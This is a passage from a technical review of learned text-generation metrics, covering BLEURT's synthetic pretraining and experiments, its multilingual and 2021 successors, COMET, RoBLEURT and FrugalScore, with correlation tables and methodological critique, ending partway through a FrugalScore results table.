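The synthetic stage runs for 800,000 steps of 32 pairs each, or 25.6 million examples, which is nearly four passes through the synthetic data. After this stage, the model can predict BLEU or an entailment probability but has no output for overall quality. Kamal Eddine and colleagues count this as a limitation of BLEURT, since it can't be used as a metric until it has been trained on human ratings. One could use the output of its BERTScore head as a metric, but that would at best reproduce BERTScore.

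Fine-tuning works as it does for plain BERT, with a new linear layer that predicts a rating *ŷ*. Training minimizes the average squared error on *N* human ratings *y*:

$$\ell_{\text{supervised}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2$$

Sellam and colleagues can measure what the synthetic stage contributes by skipping it and changing nothing else, so that only the starting point differs. They built two sizes of BLEURT this way, on the larger and the smaller public BERT, and used the same batch size and learning rate (0.00001) in both stages.

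Fine-tuning lasts 40,000 steps, a twentieth as many as the synthetic stage, and covers 1.28 million examples. For the 2017 test, Sellam and colleagues held out a tenth of the 5,360 ratings for validation, so training passes through the remaining ratings about 265 times. For the much larger 2019 set, they held out a twentieth, and training passes through the rest about nine times.

A model trained on the same few thousand examples hundreds of times can memorize them, so Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on the held-out ratings every 1,500 steps and kept the version with the highest Kendall correlation. They also split the data so that no source sentence appeared in both the training and held-out sets. Otherwise the model could have scored well by memorizing other translations of the same sentence.

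The final score takes its scale from the ratings and has no fixed range. Google Research notes that different versions of BLEURT give different scores for the same pair, so their scores can't be compared directly. Because scores for single sentences are noisy, it also recommends averaging over a whole test set before comparing systems.

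## What BLEURT's experiments showed

In most of their experiments, Sellam and colleagues compared BLEURT with an otherwise identical model that was not pretrained on synthetic data. Any difference between the two comes from the synthetic pretraining or from chance.

### Three years of news translation

The first experiment uses the WMT metrics task as its organizers intended. For each year from 2017 to 2019, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on ratings from earlier years and tested it on that year's translations into English from seven languages. The table shows averages over the seven languages. All columns give Kendall correlations except the last, which gives DARR, the official measure for 2019.

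| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2019 (DARR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| BERTScore with BERT | 0.533 | 0.310 | 0.300 | 0.321 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| Smaller BLEURT, no synthetic stage | 0.568 | 0.336 | 0.323 | 0.317 |
| Smaller BLEURT | 0.610 | 0.349 | 0.336 | 0.329 |
| Larger BLEURT, no synthetic stage | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.329 |
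| Larger BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 | 0.336 |

The synthetic stage improved both sizes of BLEURT in every year, but only modestly. In 2017 it raised the larger model's score from 0.598 to 0.625, which means the model ordered about 81% of pairs as humans did, up from 80%. In 2019 the score rose from 0.332 to 0.338, or three more pairs per thousand in the human order.

The smaller model gained more from the synthetic stage, 0.042 in 2017 and 0.013 in each of the later years. Its largest gain on a single language was for Chinese in 2017, from 0.521 to 0.595. In all three years, the smaller model with the synthetic stage had a higher average Kendall correlation than the larger model without it. A developer who can't afford to run the 24-layer network can therefore make up the difference by pretraining a smaller one on synthetic data.

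BERT accounts for much more of BLEURT's lead over earlier trained metrics than the synthetic pretraining does. On the 2018 data, RUSE reached a correlation of 0.286 with human ratings, BERT fine-tuned on the ratings alone reached 0.345, and synthetic pretraining added 0.011. Sellam and Parikh describe BLEURT as about 48% more accurate than BLEU on the 2019 data, which is roughly the ratio of the two metrics' correlations. The gap looks smaller when measured by pairs of translations, since BLEURT orders about 67% of them as people do and sentence BLEU about 61%.

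Gains of 0.01 could be due to chance, because training the same network twice usually gives slightly different results, and Sellam and colleagues report only one result for each configuration. They also give two different figures for each 2017 model trained without the synthetic stage. The larger model scores 0.598 in the main results and 0.580 in a later experiment on training time, and the smaller scores 0.568 and 0.555. They don't explain these differences, which are at least as large as the gains of 2018 and 2019.

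The synthetic stage raised the Kendall correlation in all 42 comparisons, which covered seven languages, three years and two model sizes. This consistency is the best evidence that the gains were not luck. The comparisons are not independent, because one trained model apparently scores all seven languages, but there are still six separately trained pairs of models. All six would favor the synthetic stage by chance only once in 64 times. On the official measure for each year, results were better with the synthetic stage in 38 comparisons, worse in three and tied in one.

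On DARR in 2019, the larger BLEURT tied with RoBERTa-based BERTScore at 0.336, although BLEURT had trained on 147,691 ratings and BERTScore on none. BERTScore was ahead on German, Gujarati, Russian and Chinese, and BLEURT on Finnish, Kazakh and Lithuanian. BERTScore had a stronger network, however, and scored only 0.321 with BERT, the network that BLEURT uses. Sellam and colleagues did not build a BLEURT on RoBERTa, so their results can't show how far ahead a trained metric would be with equal networks. The choice of measure also matters, because they kept the version of each model with the highest Kendall correlation on held-out ratings, and BLEURT led on Kendall for all seven languages.

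### Why the gain shrinks after 2017

The larger model's gain from pretraining fell from 0.027 in 2017 to 0.011 in 2018 and 0.006 in 2019. Sellam and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing supply of real ratings, since a model trained on more of them should have less to learn from synthetic ones.

But the test ratings also became noisier. Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, sampled 560 translations for each language pair into English and collected 15 assessments of each. Repeating this would give almost the same averages. If assessors' errors are independent, an average of 15 marks has about a quarter of the random error of a single mark. The next two rounds of the shared task did not reach 15 assessments per translation. Noise in the human ratings lowers every metric's agreement with them and shrinks the differences between metrics.

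The timing of the decline in the gain from pretraining fits noise better than growth in the training data. The training set less than doubled between the 2017 and 2018 tests, when most of the decline happened. It then grew more than fifteenfold for the 2019 test, but the smaller model's gain did not fall.

BERTScore offers a rough way to separate the two causes. It doesn't train on ratings, so its correlation fell from 0.533 to 0.310 between 2017 and 2018 only because the test data changed. The table shows how large the gain would have been if it had shrunk in the same proportion.

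| Test year | Training ratings | Larger model: gain | Larger model: gain expected from harder test data | Smaller model: gain | Smaller model: gain expected from harder test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,360 | 0.027 | – | 0.042 | – |
| 2018 | 9,492 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 2019 | 147,691 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.024 |

By this estimate, the test data explain somewhat more than half of the decline. The supply of ratings may explain the rest, as Sellam and colleagues suggest, but the large number of ratings for 2019 overstates that supply. About 94% of them come from the 2018 round, and *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 ratings, on which ESIM also trained, as singly annotated. Each one therefore carries much less information than an averaged rating from 2017.

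The 2017 gain may also be slightly inflated, because Sellam and colleagues tuned the task weights on 2017 data and reused them for the other two years.

### Training on bad translations, testing on good ones

From one WMT round to the next, translation systems improve only a little. To test BLEURT on a much wider gap, Sellam and colleagues built one out of the 2017 data, whose ratings are the most reliable. They sorted the records by human rating into ten bins of equal size, with the worst translations in bin 1 and the best in bin 10. Then they kept each record with a probability that depends on its bin *B* and on a number *α*, the skew factor:

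$$P_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{B^{\alpha}} \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{(11-B)^{\alpha}}$$

With a skew of 0, every record stays. With a training skew of 1, every record in the worst bin stays, while a record in the fifth bin has a one in five chance of staying and a record in the best bin has a one in ten chance. The test rule reverses this and favors good translations. The table shows the effect on the training set. The second column gives the shares that Sellam and colleagues report, and the last two columns are calculated from the formula.

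| Training skew | Ratings kept | Chance that a record from the best tenth stays | Share of the kept ratings that come from the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 32% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 30.3% | 10% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 3% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 11.9% | 0.1% | 84% |

At a skew of 3.0, about 640 ratings remain, and the model is unlikely to train on any translation from the best tenth. Sellam and colleagues varied the training skew and the test skew separately, so they could pair, for example, a normal training set with a test set of excellent translations.

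As the test skew rose, every metric, including BLEU and BERTScore, correlated less with human judgement. Ma and colleagues found the same effect among real systems in 2019. Over all 22 English-to-German systems, BLEU had a system-level correlation of 0.969 with human judgement. Over the best ten systems it fell below 0.5, and over the best six or four it was negative. A single very poor system accounted for much of the 0.969 correlation. A fair test of BLEURT's resistance to drift therefore compares it with BLEU and BERTScore on the same test set.

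Without the synthetic stage, BLEURT agreed with people less than BERTScore did once the training skew reached 1.0. From 1.5 on, when it had been fine-tuned on about a thousand mostly poor translations and had to judge good ones, it also did worse than sentence BLEU, which counts shared words. With the synthetic stage, BLEURT fell below these baselines only at a skew of 3.0.

This is probably because the synthetic pairs range from near copies of the reference to empty strings, and their signals grade that whole range. After the synthetic stage, the model can already tell a slight change from a serious one, so it mainly needs the ratings to learn how much each kind of difference matters to people. A model that skips this stage learns only from the ratings, and here nearly all of them are for poor translations.

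The experiment doesn't separate the effect of drift from the effect of having less training data, though. Raising the skew makes the training set worse and smaller, and Sellam and colleagues did not train on a random sample of the same size for comparison. Some of the performance loss at a skew of 1.5 may come from having 1,100 ratings instead of 5,300. The synthetic stage helps in either case, but it's unclear from these results how much of its benefit is protection against drift.

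The artificial skew is probably also harsher than one year of real progress. The ordinary tests on 2018 and 2019 data already included some real drift, because the systems tested were newer than the training ratings, and the synthetic stage added at most 0.013 there. The skewed results matter most to someone who trains a metric once and uses it for several years.

### From translations to descriptions of data

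The third experiment uses a different task, taken from *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017), in which systems turn small sets of facts into text. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a property and a value. Given the invented triples *Mill Bridge, designer, Ana Ruiz* and *Mill Bridge, opened, 1931*, a system might write *Ana Ruiz designed Mill Bridge, which opened in 1931*. The system has to decide how to refer to each thing, which facts to combine and where to end a sentence.

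Each input has one to five triples. The organizers published human ratings of nine systems on 223 inputs, with separate marks for semantics, grammar and fluency. Sellam and colleagues extracted 4,677 candidate-reference pairs from this collection. These pairs cover only about 2,000 rated texts, most of which appear more than once because an input can have up to three references. When a text had several references, BLEURT scored it against each one and kept the highest score.

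Each of the three qualities became a separate prediction task. For each one, Sellam and colleagues compared three versions of the larger model:

| Version | Training before the WebNLG ratings | What it needed on WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | none | about a third of the data to beat the older metrics on most tasks |
| Synthetic stage only | synthetic pairs | competitive with 836 pairs |
| Full BLEURT | synthetic pairs, then WMT ratings from 2016 to 2018 | comparable to BERTScore with no WebNLG ratings |

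The older metrics were BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference. Even after training on a third of the data, plain BERT trailed them on semantics when tested on systems it had not seen.

Sellam and colleagues split the data into training and test sets in two ways. When they split it by input, the model trained on text about some sets of facts and scored text about others, but the same nine systems produced both. When they split it by system, the model scored systems whose output was not in its training data, which is what a developer with a new system needs. The 836 pairs come from the easier split, by input. They cover 38 inputs, so they contain at most 342 different texts. In the split by system, the smallest training set had 1,174 pairs.

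The first two versions differ only in the synthetic stage, so comparing them supports the claim that synthetic pairs reduce the number of human ratings needed for a new task. The result without any WebNLG ratings is harder to credit to the synthetic stage, because Sellam and colleagues did not test a BERT trained on the WMT ratings without the synthetic pairs. The WMT ratings alone might have been enough to match BERTScore. Matching BERTScore, which needs no ratings, is also a modest result for a model trained on both synthetic pairs and WMT ratings.

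### Which signals help

Sellam and colleagues then measured the contribution of each signal on the 2017 data in two ways. They ran the synthetic stage with a single signal and compared the result with a model that had skipped the stage. They also used all the signals except one and compared the result with the full BLEURT. The two comparisons can differ because a signal that is useful alone may add nothing to the full set if the other signals already contain the same information.

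Both designs gave the same result for most signals. BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation likelihoods improved the final metric, and removing any of them made it worse. BLEU and ROUGE had a negative effect. Sellam and colleagues draw no conclusion about the flag that marks back-translated pairs.

The BLEURT paper attributes the pattern to differences in how well the signals agree with human ratings, since a signal that agrees poorly can harm the model. The 2017 correlations are consistent with this, as sentence BLEU had a Kendall correlation of 0.324 with human ratings and BERTScore had 0.533. BLEU also systematically gives good paraphrases low scores, so a model pretrained to predict BLEU on millions of back-translated sentences learns to mark down harmless rewording. Fine-tuning on human ratings then has to undo this, and in 2017 there were only a few thousand ratings.

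Sellam and colleagues kept BLEU and ROUGE anyway. They argue that removing them might slightly improve results on the 2017 data but could hurt on future tasks where these scores do agree with human ratings. This argument fits their general preference for breadth, but they didn't test it, though they could have repeated the comparison on WebNLG.

Sellam and colleagues tuned the task weights on the same 2017 set-up with all the signals present, which gives the full set an advantage over any set with a signal missing. The damage from removing BERTScore or entailment may therefore look worse than it is. Removing BLEU and ROUGE helped even though the weights were tuned with them included, which makes the evidence against them stronger. In the runs with a single signal, the weight should hardly matter because it only rescales the loss.

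The last of these experiments varied the length of pretraining on synthetic pairs. Most of the gain came in the first half of the schedule, which was 400,000 steps or about two passes through the 6.5 million pairs. More passes would therefore probably not help much, although Sellam and colleagues did not test whether a larger or more varied set of pairs would.

### Whole systems, a rival and other languages

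All of these results concern single sentences, but developers mostly want to know which of two systems is better. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) reports system-level Pearson correlations for the 2019 translations into English, where BLEURT averaged 0.981 and BERTScore 0.966. Each metric was ahead on three of the seven languages, and they tied on one. About three quarters of BLEURT's lead came from a single language, where it scored 0.980 and BERTScore 0.901. The comparison doesn't include a version of BLEURT without the synthetic stage, so it can't show whether synthetic pairs help in ranking systems.

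COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) soon did better than BLEURT at scoring individual sentences, without any synthetic stage. It started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and used the source sentence as well as the reference and the candidate. Rei and colleagues trained one version on pairs of translations from the 2017 and 2018 WMT ratings, so that the better translation of each pair ended up closer to the source and the reference. On the official 2019 measure, this version beat BLEURT on five of the seven languages into English. The result shows that a metric could reach the top of the 2019 rankings with ratings alone. It doesn't prove that synthetic pairs are useless, because COMET also differs from BLEURT in its network, inputs and training objective. Rei and colleagues did not repeat the test with skewed or very scarce ratings, where the synthetic stage had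 helped BLEURT most.

COMET also covers many languages, while the first BLEURT scores only English. BLEURT's starting network, Wikipedia sentences and entailment model are all English, so a version for another language needs to replace all three. For the 2020 WMT competition, Sellam and colleagues extended BLEURT to 14 language pairs with human ratings and four without.

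## BLEURT's successors, 2020 to 2021: dropping or rebuilding the synthetic stage

For the 2020 WMT competition, Sellam and colleagues built a multilingual version of BLEURT from mBERT, the public multilingual version of BERT. Their early experiments with non-English signals were inconclusive, and they published no figures from them. They left the synthetic stage out of the multilingual metric.

Sellam and colleagues replaced the synthetic stage with more human ratings. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT directly on all the WMT ratings they had, for translations into English and into other languages, because models trained on several languages had often done better than models trained on one, possibly because the pooled set of ratings was larger. The ratings from 2015 to 2018 gave them 216,541 sentence pairs in eight languages, and they tested the result on the 2019 data. For the competition,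 they added the 2019 ratings, which brought 289,895 more pairs and four more languages.

Sellam and colleagues tried the 12-layer mBERT and a 24-layer network, mBERT-WMT, that they trained themselves on the languages of the WMT competitions. They gave mBERT-WMT a new vocabulary because mBERT's does not cover the alphabets of Pashto, Khmer and Inuktitut. The ordinary pre-training of mBERT-WMT ran for a million steps of 4,096 sequences each, about 160 times as many examples as BLEURT's synthetic stage used. Dropping the synthetic stage therefore saved little computing, but it removed the need for translation and entailment models in every language, since mBERT-WMT needs only raw text.

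### Languages without ratings

A multilingual metric can score text in a language for which it has no ratings, as long as its network was pretrained on plain text in that language. This is called zero-shot evaluation. The 2015 to 2018 ratings contain no translations into Gujarati, Kazakh or Lithuanian, so the 2019 data can be used to test it. The table gives DARR for translation from English. The last row comes from Rei and colleagues, who trained the ranking version of COMET only on ratings from 2017 and 2018.

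| Metric | Gujarati | Kazakh | Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.558 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| mBERT, fine-tuned on ratings | 0.550 | 0.529 | 0.516 |
| mBERT-WMT, fine-tuned on ratings | 0.577 | 0.558 | 0.584 |
| COMET, ranking version | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.665 |

The larger network, mBERT-WMT, beat every rival that Sellam and colleagues listed on Gujarati, Kazakh and Lithuanian, although COMET, which they did not list, did better. The smaller mBERT beat BERTScore only on Lithuanian, so ratings from other languages were not enough by themselves on Gujarati and Kazakh. Having ratings for a language did not guarantee that the larger network would do better either. On English to Russian, where ratings existed, mBERT-WMT scored 0.492 and the smaller mBERT 0.592. mBERT-WMT also trailed on Chinese, and Sellam and colleagues submitted a Chinese-only BERT for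 that language.

The 2020 competition provided a second test, with four target languages that had no earlier ratings. *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports system-level Pearson correlations with and without outliers, which are translation systems whose human scores lie far from the median. The table shows the correlations without outliers, calculated from 8 to 12 systems per language.

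| Translation from English into | Multilingual BLEURT | YiSi-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.828 | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| Japanese | 0.953 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| Tamil | 0.814 | 0.909 | 0.829 |
| Inuktitut (news) | 0.155 | −0.014 | 0.111 |

Multilingual BLEURT beat BLEU on Polish but trailed it on Japanese and Tamil. On Inuktitut, its correlation was 0.762 over all eleven systems but fell to 0.155 when the organizers removed three outliers, so it separated the outliers from the rest but ranked the other eight poorly. With so few systems, small differences in this table are not meaningful, but the results are clearly weaker than the 2019 figures suggested.

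### The English comparison

For translation into English, Sellam and colleagues kept the synthetic stage. They also submitted plain BERT models fine-tuned on ratings without that stage. The table shows results on the 2019 data, with the last column recalculated to leave out Gujarati.

| Model | Synthetic stage | Sentence level (DARR) | System level (Pearson) | System level without Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
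| English BLEURT, 24 layers | yes | 0.339 | 0.966 | 0.983 |
| Plain BERT, 24 layers | no | 0.326 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| Plain BERT, 12 layers | no | 0.296 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| mBERT-WMT, 24 layers | no | 0.335 | 0.955 | 0.978 |

BLEURT was the best of these at judging single sentences, and the small plain BERT was the best at ranking whole systems. The small BERT's lead in ranking systems comes from Gujarati to English, where it scored 0.930, compared with 0.865 for BLEURT and 0.819 for the larger plain BERT. The three are nearly equal on the other six languages, so the system-level figures don't favor BLEURT or plain BERT.

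The sentence-level gap of 0.013 between BLEURT and the plain BERT of the same size is not a reliable measure of what the synthetic stage adds, because retraining alone can move such scores by as much. In the original BLEURT experiments, Sellam and colleagues found a gap of only 0.007 on the same test. The small BERT without the synthetic stage scored 0.317 in those experiments and 0.296 in the later paper. Sellam and colleagues also searched over six learning rates and used the 2019 data to choose settings, so their scores were not on wholly unseen data.

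The comparison from the 2020 competition is also flawed because, according to Mathur and colleagues, BLEURT trained on ratings from 2015 to 2019 and the plain models only on ratings from 2015 to 2018. Sellam and colleagues describe the set-ups as identical apart from the missing synthetic stage. The extra year of ratings could explain why BLEURT had a higher system-level correlation than the plain BERT of the same size on nine of the ten languages translated into English, mostly by less than 0.03.

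The 2020 metrics ranked in a different order when compared with better human judgements. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) compared them with MQM ratings, for which professional translators mark each error and its severity. On Chinese to English, the sentence-level Pearson correlation was 0.460 for multilingual BLEURT, 0.446 for the small plain BERT and 0.437 for English BLEURT. The two models without synthetic pairs were slightly ahead, although this is only one language pair. On English to German, multilingual BLEURT scored 0.410 and the main COMET model 0.349.

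The BLEURT team returned to generated data in its main entry for 2021, BLEURT-20, described in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021). BLEURT-20 starts from Rebalanced mBERT, the network that Pu and colleagues used for their compact metrics, and trains on the ratings from 2015 to 2019 mixed with two kinds of artificial pair. In a "perfect" pair the candidate is a copy of the reference, and in a "catastrophic" pair it is a string of random tokens. These pairs need no BLEU or entailment signal, because their quality is obvious from how they were made. They presumably teach the model where the two ends of the scale lie.

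BLEURT-20 remained competitive with later metrics. It was among the statistically best metrics in ten of the conditions that Freitag and colleagues tested, compared with eleven for the leading entry. It still appeared in the 2024 competition, for which *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 0.686 for BLEURT-20 and 0.695 for COMET-22, a later version of COMET.

### How COMET scores a translation

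The second response to BLEURT kept the synthetic stage but took its labels from COMET. BLEURT feeds the reference and the candidate into the network together. COMET passes the source, the candidate and the reference through XLM-RoBERTa separately. For each token it blends the vectors from the network's different layers, using weights it learns in training, and then it averages over the tokens. Each text thus becomes one vector: *s* for the source, *c* for the candidate and *r* for the reference. The version that predicts a rating joins these into one long vector,

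$$x = [\,c;\; r;\; c \odot s;\; c \odot r;\; |c - s|;\; |c - r|\,]$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The products and differences show the next part of the model directly where the candidate departs from the other two texts. A small neural network turns *x* into a score, and training minimizes the squared error against human ratings. Rei and colleagues left *s* itself out of the list, because adding it helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs and by a negligible amount.

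Rei and colleagues trained three models, each on a different kind of rating: direct assessments, the amount of editing a person needed to correct each translation, and MQM scores for 12,000 customer-support messages. The main COMET model in the 2020 competition was trained to predict direct assessments from 2017 to 2019. None of these models was trained on synthetic pairs.

### RoBLEURT: real translations with COMET's scores

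Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RoBLEURT Submission for the WMT2021 Metrics Task*, suspected that two features of BLEURT's synthetic stage did harm. Its sentences came from Wikipedia and were unrelated to translation, and some of its labels came from unreliable metrics such as BLEU. The original BLEURT experiments had already partly supported the suspicion about labels, since removing BLEU and ROUGE improved the results.

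Wan and colleagues built their pairs from the training data of the WMT translation competitions, which contains source sentences and human translations. They used the data that pairs English with Czech, German, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Their own translation engines translated the source sentences, which gave a candidate for every human reference. They then deleted random words from 30% of the candidates, because modern engines produce few bad translations and the model needs some in its training data. They scored each candidate with COMET and standardized the scores.

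This gave 2 million examples per language pair, or 10 million in all. Each had a single label, whereas each of BLEURT's sentence pairs had 15 numbers from nine tasks. The synthetic stage ran for 500,000 steps. Wan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2019.

RoBLEURT is a weighted combination of two kinds of model. One reads the source, candidate and reference, and the other reads only the candidate and reference. Wan and colleagues intended the second for languages such as Khmer and Pashto, for which they had neither good translation engines nor large collections of translations. They could reuse the same 10 million examples for it by removing the source, since the candidates and references are all in English.

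The table shows DARR, multiplied by 100, on the 2020 data for translation into English. The first four rows are for models that read the source.

| Model | Czech | German | Japanese | Russian | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic stage | 10.6 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 18.6 |
| Synthetic stage, all human ratings as they are | 9.1 | 45.0 | 23.5 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 19.1 |
| Synthetic stage, noisy ratings removed | 13.4 | 46.8 | 26.1 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 22.4 |
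| Synthetic stage, noisy ratings rescored | 14.1 | 47.9 | 28.7 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| COMET, 2020 entry | 12.9 | 48.5 | 27.4 | 15.6 | 17.1 | 24.3 |
| RoBLEURT, combined models | 15.2 | 49.3 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 25.7 |

Wan and colleagues measured the effect of the synthetic stage by comparing the first row with the fourth. On Japanese, the stage raised the score from 21.4 to 28.7, meaning the model put about 64% of pairs in the human order, up from 61%. The gain averaged 4.8 points over the five languages, while the larger BLEURT had gained about one point or less in 2018 and 2019. They did not run their recipe with Wikipedia sentences or with BLEU as the label, so it is unclear which of their changes mattered.

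### Rescoring the human ratings

Wan and colleagues also distrusted the human ratings from 2018 and 2019, which make up most of the training data. They trained several RoBLEURT models on different portions of the ratings and added the published COMET and BLEURT models. When these models ranked a translation very differently, Wan and colleagues treated its human rating as noisy and replaced it with the models' scores.

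About 237,000 of the 247,000 ratings were noisy. Wan and colleagues write that simply removing them does not help, but their own figures show an improvement on all five languages, from an average of 19.1 to 22.4. Training on the remaining 10,000 or so ratings therefore worked better than training on all 247,000, at least for a model that had been through the synthetic stage. Rescoring the noisy ratings added another point. These results fit the earlier evidence that the 2018 ratings, with one annotator each, carry little information. Freitag and colleagues found that most automatic metrics agreed with professional translators better than the WMT direct assessments did.

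All of RoBLEURT's figures on the 2020 data are probably somewhat too high, because Wan and colleagues used those data to choose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) in the synthetic stage and again as the development set in fine-tuning. The COMET and BLEURT teams submitted their 2020 scores before any 2020 ratings existed. The comparison between models with and without the synthetic stage is less affected, because both used the 2020 data in fine-tuning. RoBLEURT's lead over COMET is more doubtful. The single model with rescored ratings averaged less than COMET, and only the combination scored higher. Wan and colleagues do not report how they set the combination's weights.

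The 2021 competition tested RoBLEURT on unseen data, but only for one or two language pairs. For Chinese to English, Freitag and colleagues placed it among the best metrics in three of six conditions. BLEURT-20 was among the best in one condition, and the main COMET entry, which was also trained on MQM ratings, in four.

### Human ratings inside the labels

Human ratings of translations affected BLEURT's pretraining on synthetic pairs only through the task weights. RoBLEURT's pretraining labels all come from COMET, a model that Rei and colleagues had trained on such ratings. The same judgements can therefore reach RoBLEURT twice, first through COMET's scores on 10 million new examples and then directly in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also relies heavily on models, because most of the human ratings were candidates for rescoring.

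COMET is a much better teacher than BLEU for this purpose. On the 2020 Russian data, COMET reached a DARR of 15.6 on the table's scale, while sentence BLEU scored −0.5, which means it ordered translations no better than chance. A model that learns to predict BLEU there learns nothing about what people prefer. However, COMET must first be trained on enough human ratings, which BLEURT's signals did not require.

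A trained teacher can also pass on its weaknesses. Freitag and colleagues deleted one sentence from each of 88 human translations and checked whether a metric gave the damaged version a lower score. The COMET model trained on MQM ratings did so in 41 cases, slightly worse than guessing, while RoBLEURT did so in 80 and BLEURT-20 in 84. Wan and colleagues say their labels came from COMET but do not specify which version, so it is unclear whether RoBLEURT's teacher had this weakness. If it did, training on candidates with missing words may have kept RoBLEURT from inheriting it.

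## FrugalScore, 2021: small models trained to reproduce BERTScore and MoverScore

Wan and colleagues used COMET's scores to build a more accurate metric, whereas Kamal Eddine and colleagues wanted one that needs less compute. FrugalScore is a set of twelve small BERT models, each trained to output the score that one compute-intensive metric, its teacher, would give a pair of texts. The teachers are BERTScore run on three networks of increasing size and MoverScore run on one. None of the teachers was trained on human ratings, so a FrugalScore model doesn't need them either, although a user can fine-tune it on some at the end.

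### Building the pairs

Kamal Eddine and colleagues wanted training pairs like the references and candidates that a metric scores in practice, which are related in meaning and often paraphrase each other. FrugalScore's pairs come from news summaries, film subtitles and Wikipedia, while BLEURT's all start from Wikipedia.

FrugalScore generated its summaries from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with human-written summaries. It fine-tuned four text generators on 50,000 of the articles and had each one summarize all 287,112 articles in the training set. Two were different sizes of BART, a network trained to restore damaged text. The others were mBART, its multilingual version, and BARThez, a related French model. FrugalScore deliberately kept the 50,000 articles in the pool because the generators should summarize familiar articles better than new ones, which would make the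 summaries vary more in quality.

Each article has five summaries, including the human one, which make ten pairs. Six of these pairs contain no human text. This does little harm, because BERTScore's F1 is the same whichever text is the reference.

Kamal Eddine and colleagues made paraphrases by translating English sentences from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, into French, Arabic and German and then back into English. This gave four versions of each sentence, counting the original, and so six pairs.

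FrugalScore used 2 million Wikipedia passages, with lengths spread evenly between 1 and 200 words. Half the tokens of each passage were masked in short runs averaging three tokens, a fifth of the masked text was replaced with random tokens, and the sentences were shuffled. BART then tried to reconstruct the passage, and its output was paired with the original. The random tokens were meant to produce some badly broken reconstructions.

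Kamal Eddine and colleagues write that they sampled 4.5 million pairs uniformly from each source. That figure must be the total rather than the number per source, because Wikipedia yields only 2 million pairs and the summaries 2.87 million. If the shares are equal, each source supplied 1.5 million.

### One label, one loss

Each pair gets one score from each teacher. For BERTScore this is the F1 score, and for MoverScore it is the version that compares single words and weights them by IDF. Each FrugalScore model trains on only one teacher's scores, while each of BLEURT's pairs has 15 numbers from nine tasks.

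The student models, which learn these scores, start from three miniature BERT models already pretrained in the usual way for BERT. BERT-Tiny has 2 layers and vectors of 128 numbers. BERT-Small has 4 layers and BERT-Medium has 8, both with vectors of 512. Training follows BLEURT's fine-tuning, except that the target is the teacher's score instead of a human rating. Both texts go in as one input, a linear layer on the CLS vector predicts the score, and the loss is squared error.

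Training makes three passes through the pairs, for a total of 13.5 million examples, about half as many as in BLEURT's synthetic stage. On one graphics card, training took 10 hours for a Tiny student, 24 for a Small one and 33 for a Medium one.

The student learns to predict the teacher's score directly from the two texts, including the effect of the teacher's rule for matching words. A student of MoverScore therefore never solves the transport problem that MoverScore uses to match words. Its running time depends on its own size, not on the teacher's speed. Kamal Eddine and colleagues call this a major advantage because language models keep growing.

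The teacher still has to score every training pair once. Kamal Eddine and colleagues don't report how long that took, but it can be roughly estimated for MoverScore from their timings. MoverScore took 301 minutes to score a test collection of about 37,700 pairs of summaries, or almost half a second per pair. At that rate, 1.5 million pairs of similar length would take about eight days.

### Tests on summaries and translations

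Kamal Eddine and colleagues tested the students, without fine-tuning, on machine-written summaries and translations. The summaries come from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), whose yearly contests from 2008 to 2011 each had 43 to 58 systems summarize 44 to 48 groups of documents, each with four human reference summaries. Judges gave each machine summary a pyramid score, which measures how much of the references' important content it captures, and a responsiveness score, which covers content and readability. The translations are into English and come from the 2019 WMT competition.

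The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores for single texts, multiplied by 100. The TAC figures use the pyramid score and average over the four years, and the WMT figures average over seven languages. The rows without a teacher are for ordinary BERTScore run on the miniature network.

| Test | Teacher | Teacher's own result | Tiny student | Small student | Medium student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
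| TAC | none (BERTScore on the miniature) | – | 55.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| TAC | BERTScore, BERT-base | 64.7 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| TAC | BERTScore, RoBERTa-large | 64.2 | 60.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| TAC | BERTScore, DeBERTa-XLarge | 64.5 | 61.7 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| TAC | MoverScore, BERT-base | 66.5 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| WMT | none (BERTScore on the miniature) | – | 37.6 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| WMT | BERTScore, BERT-base | 41.9 | 38.4 | 41.3 | 41.9 |
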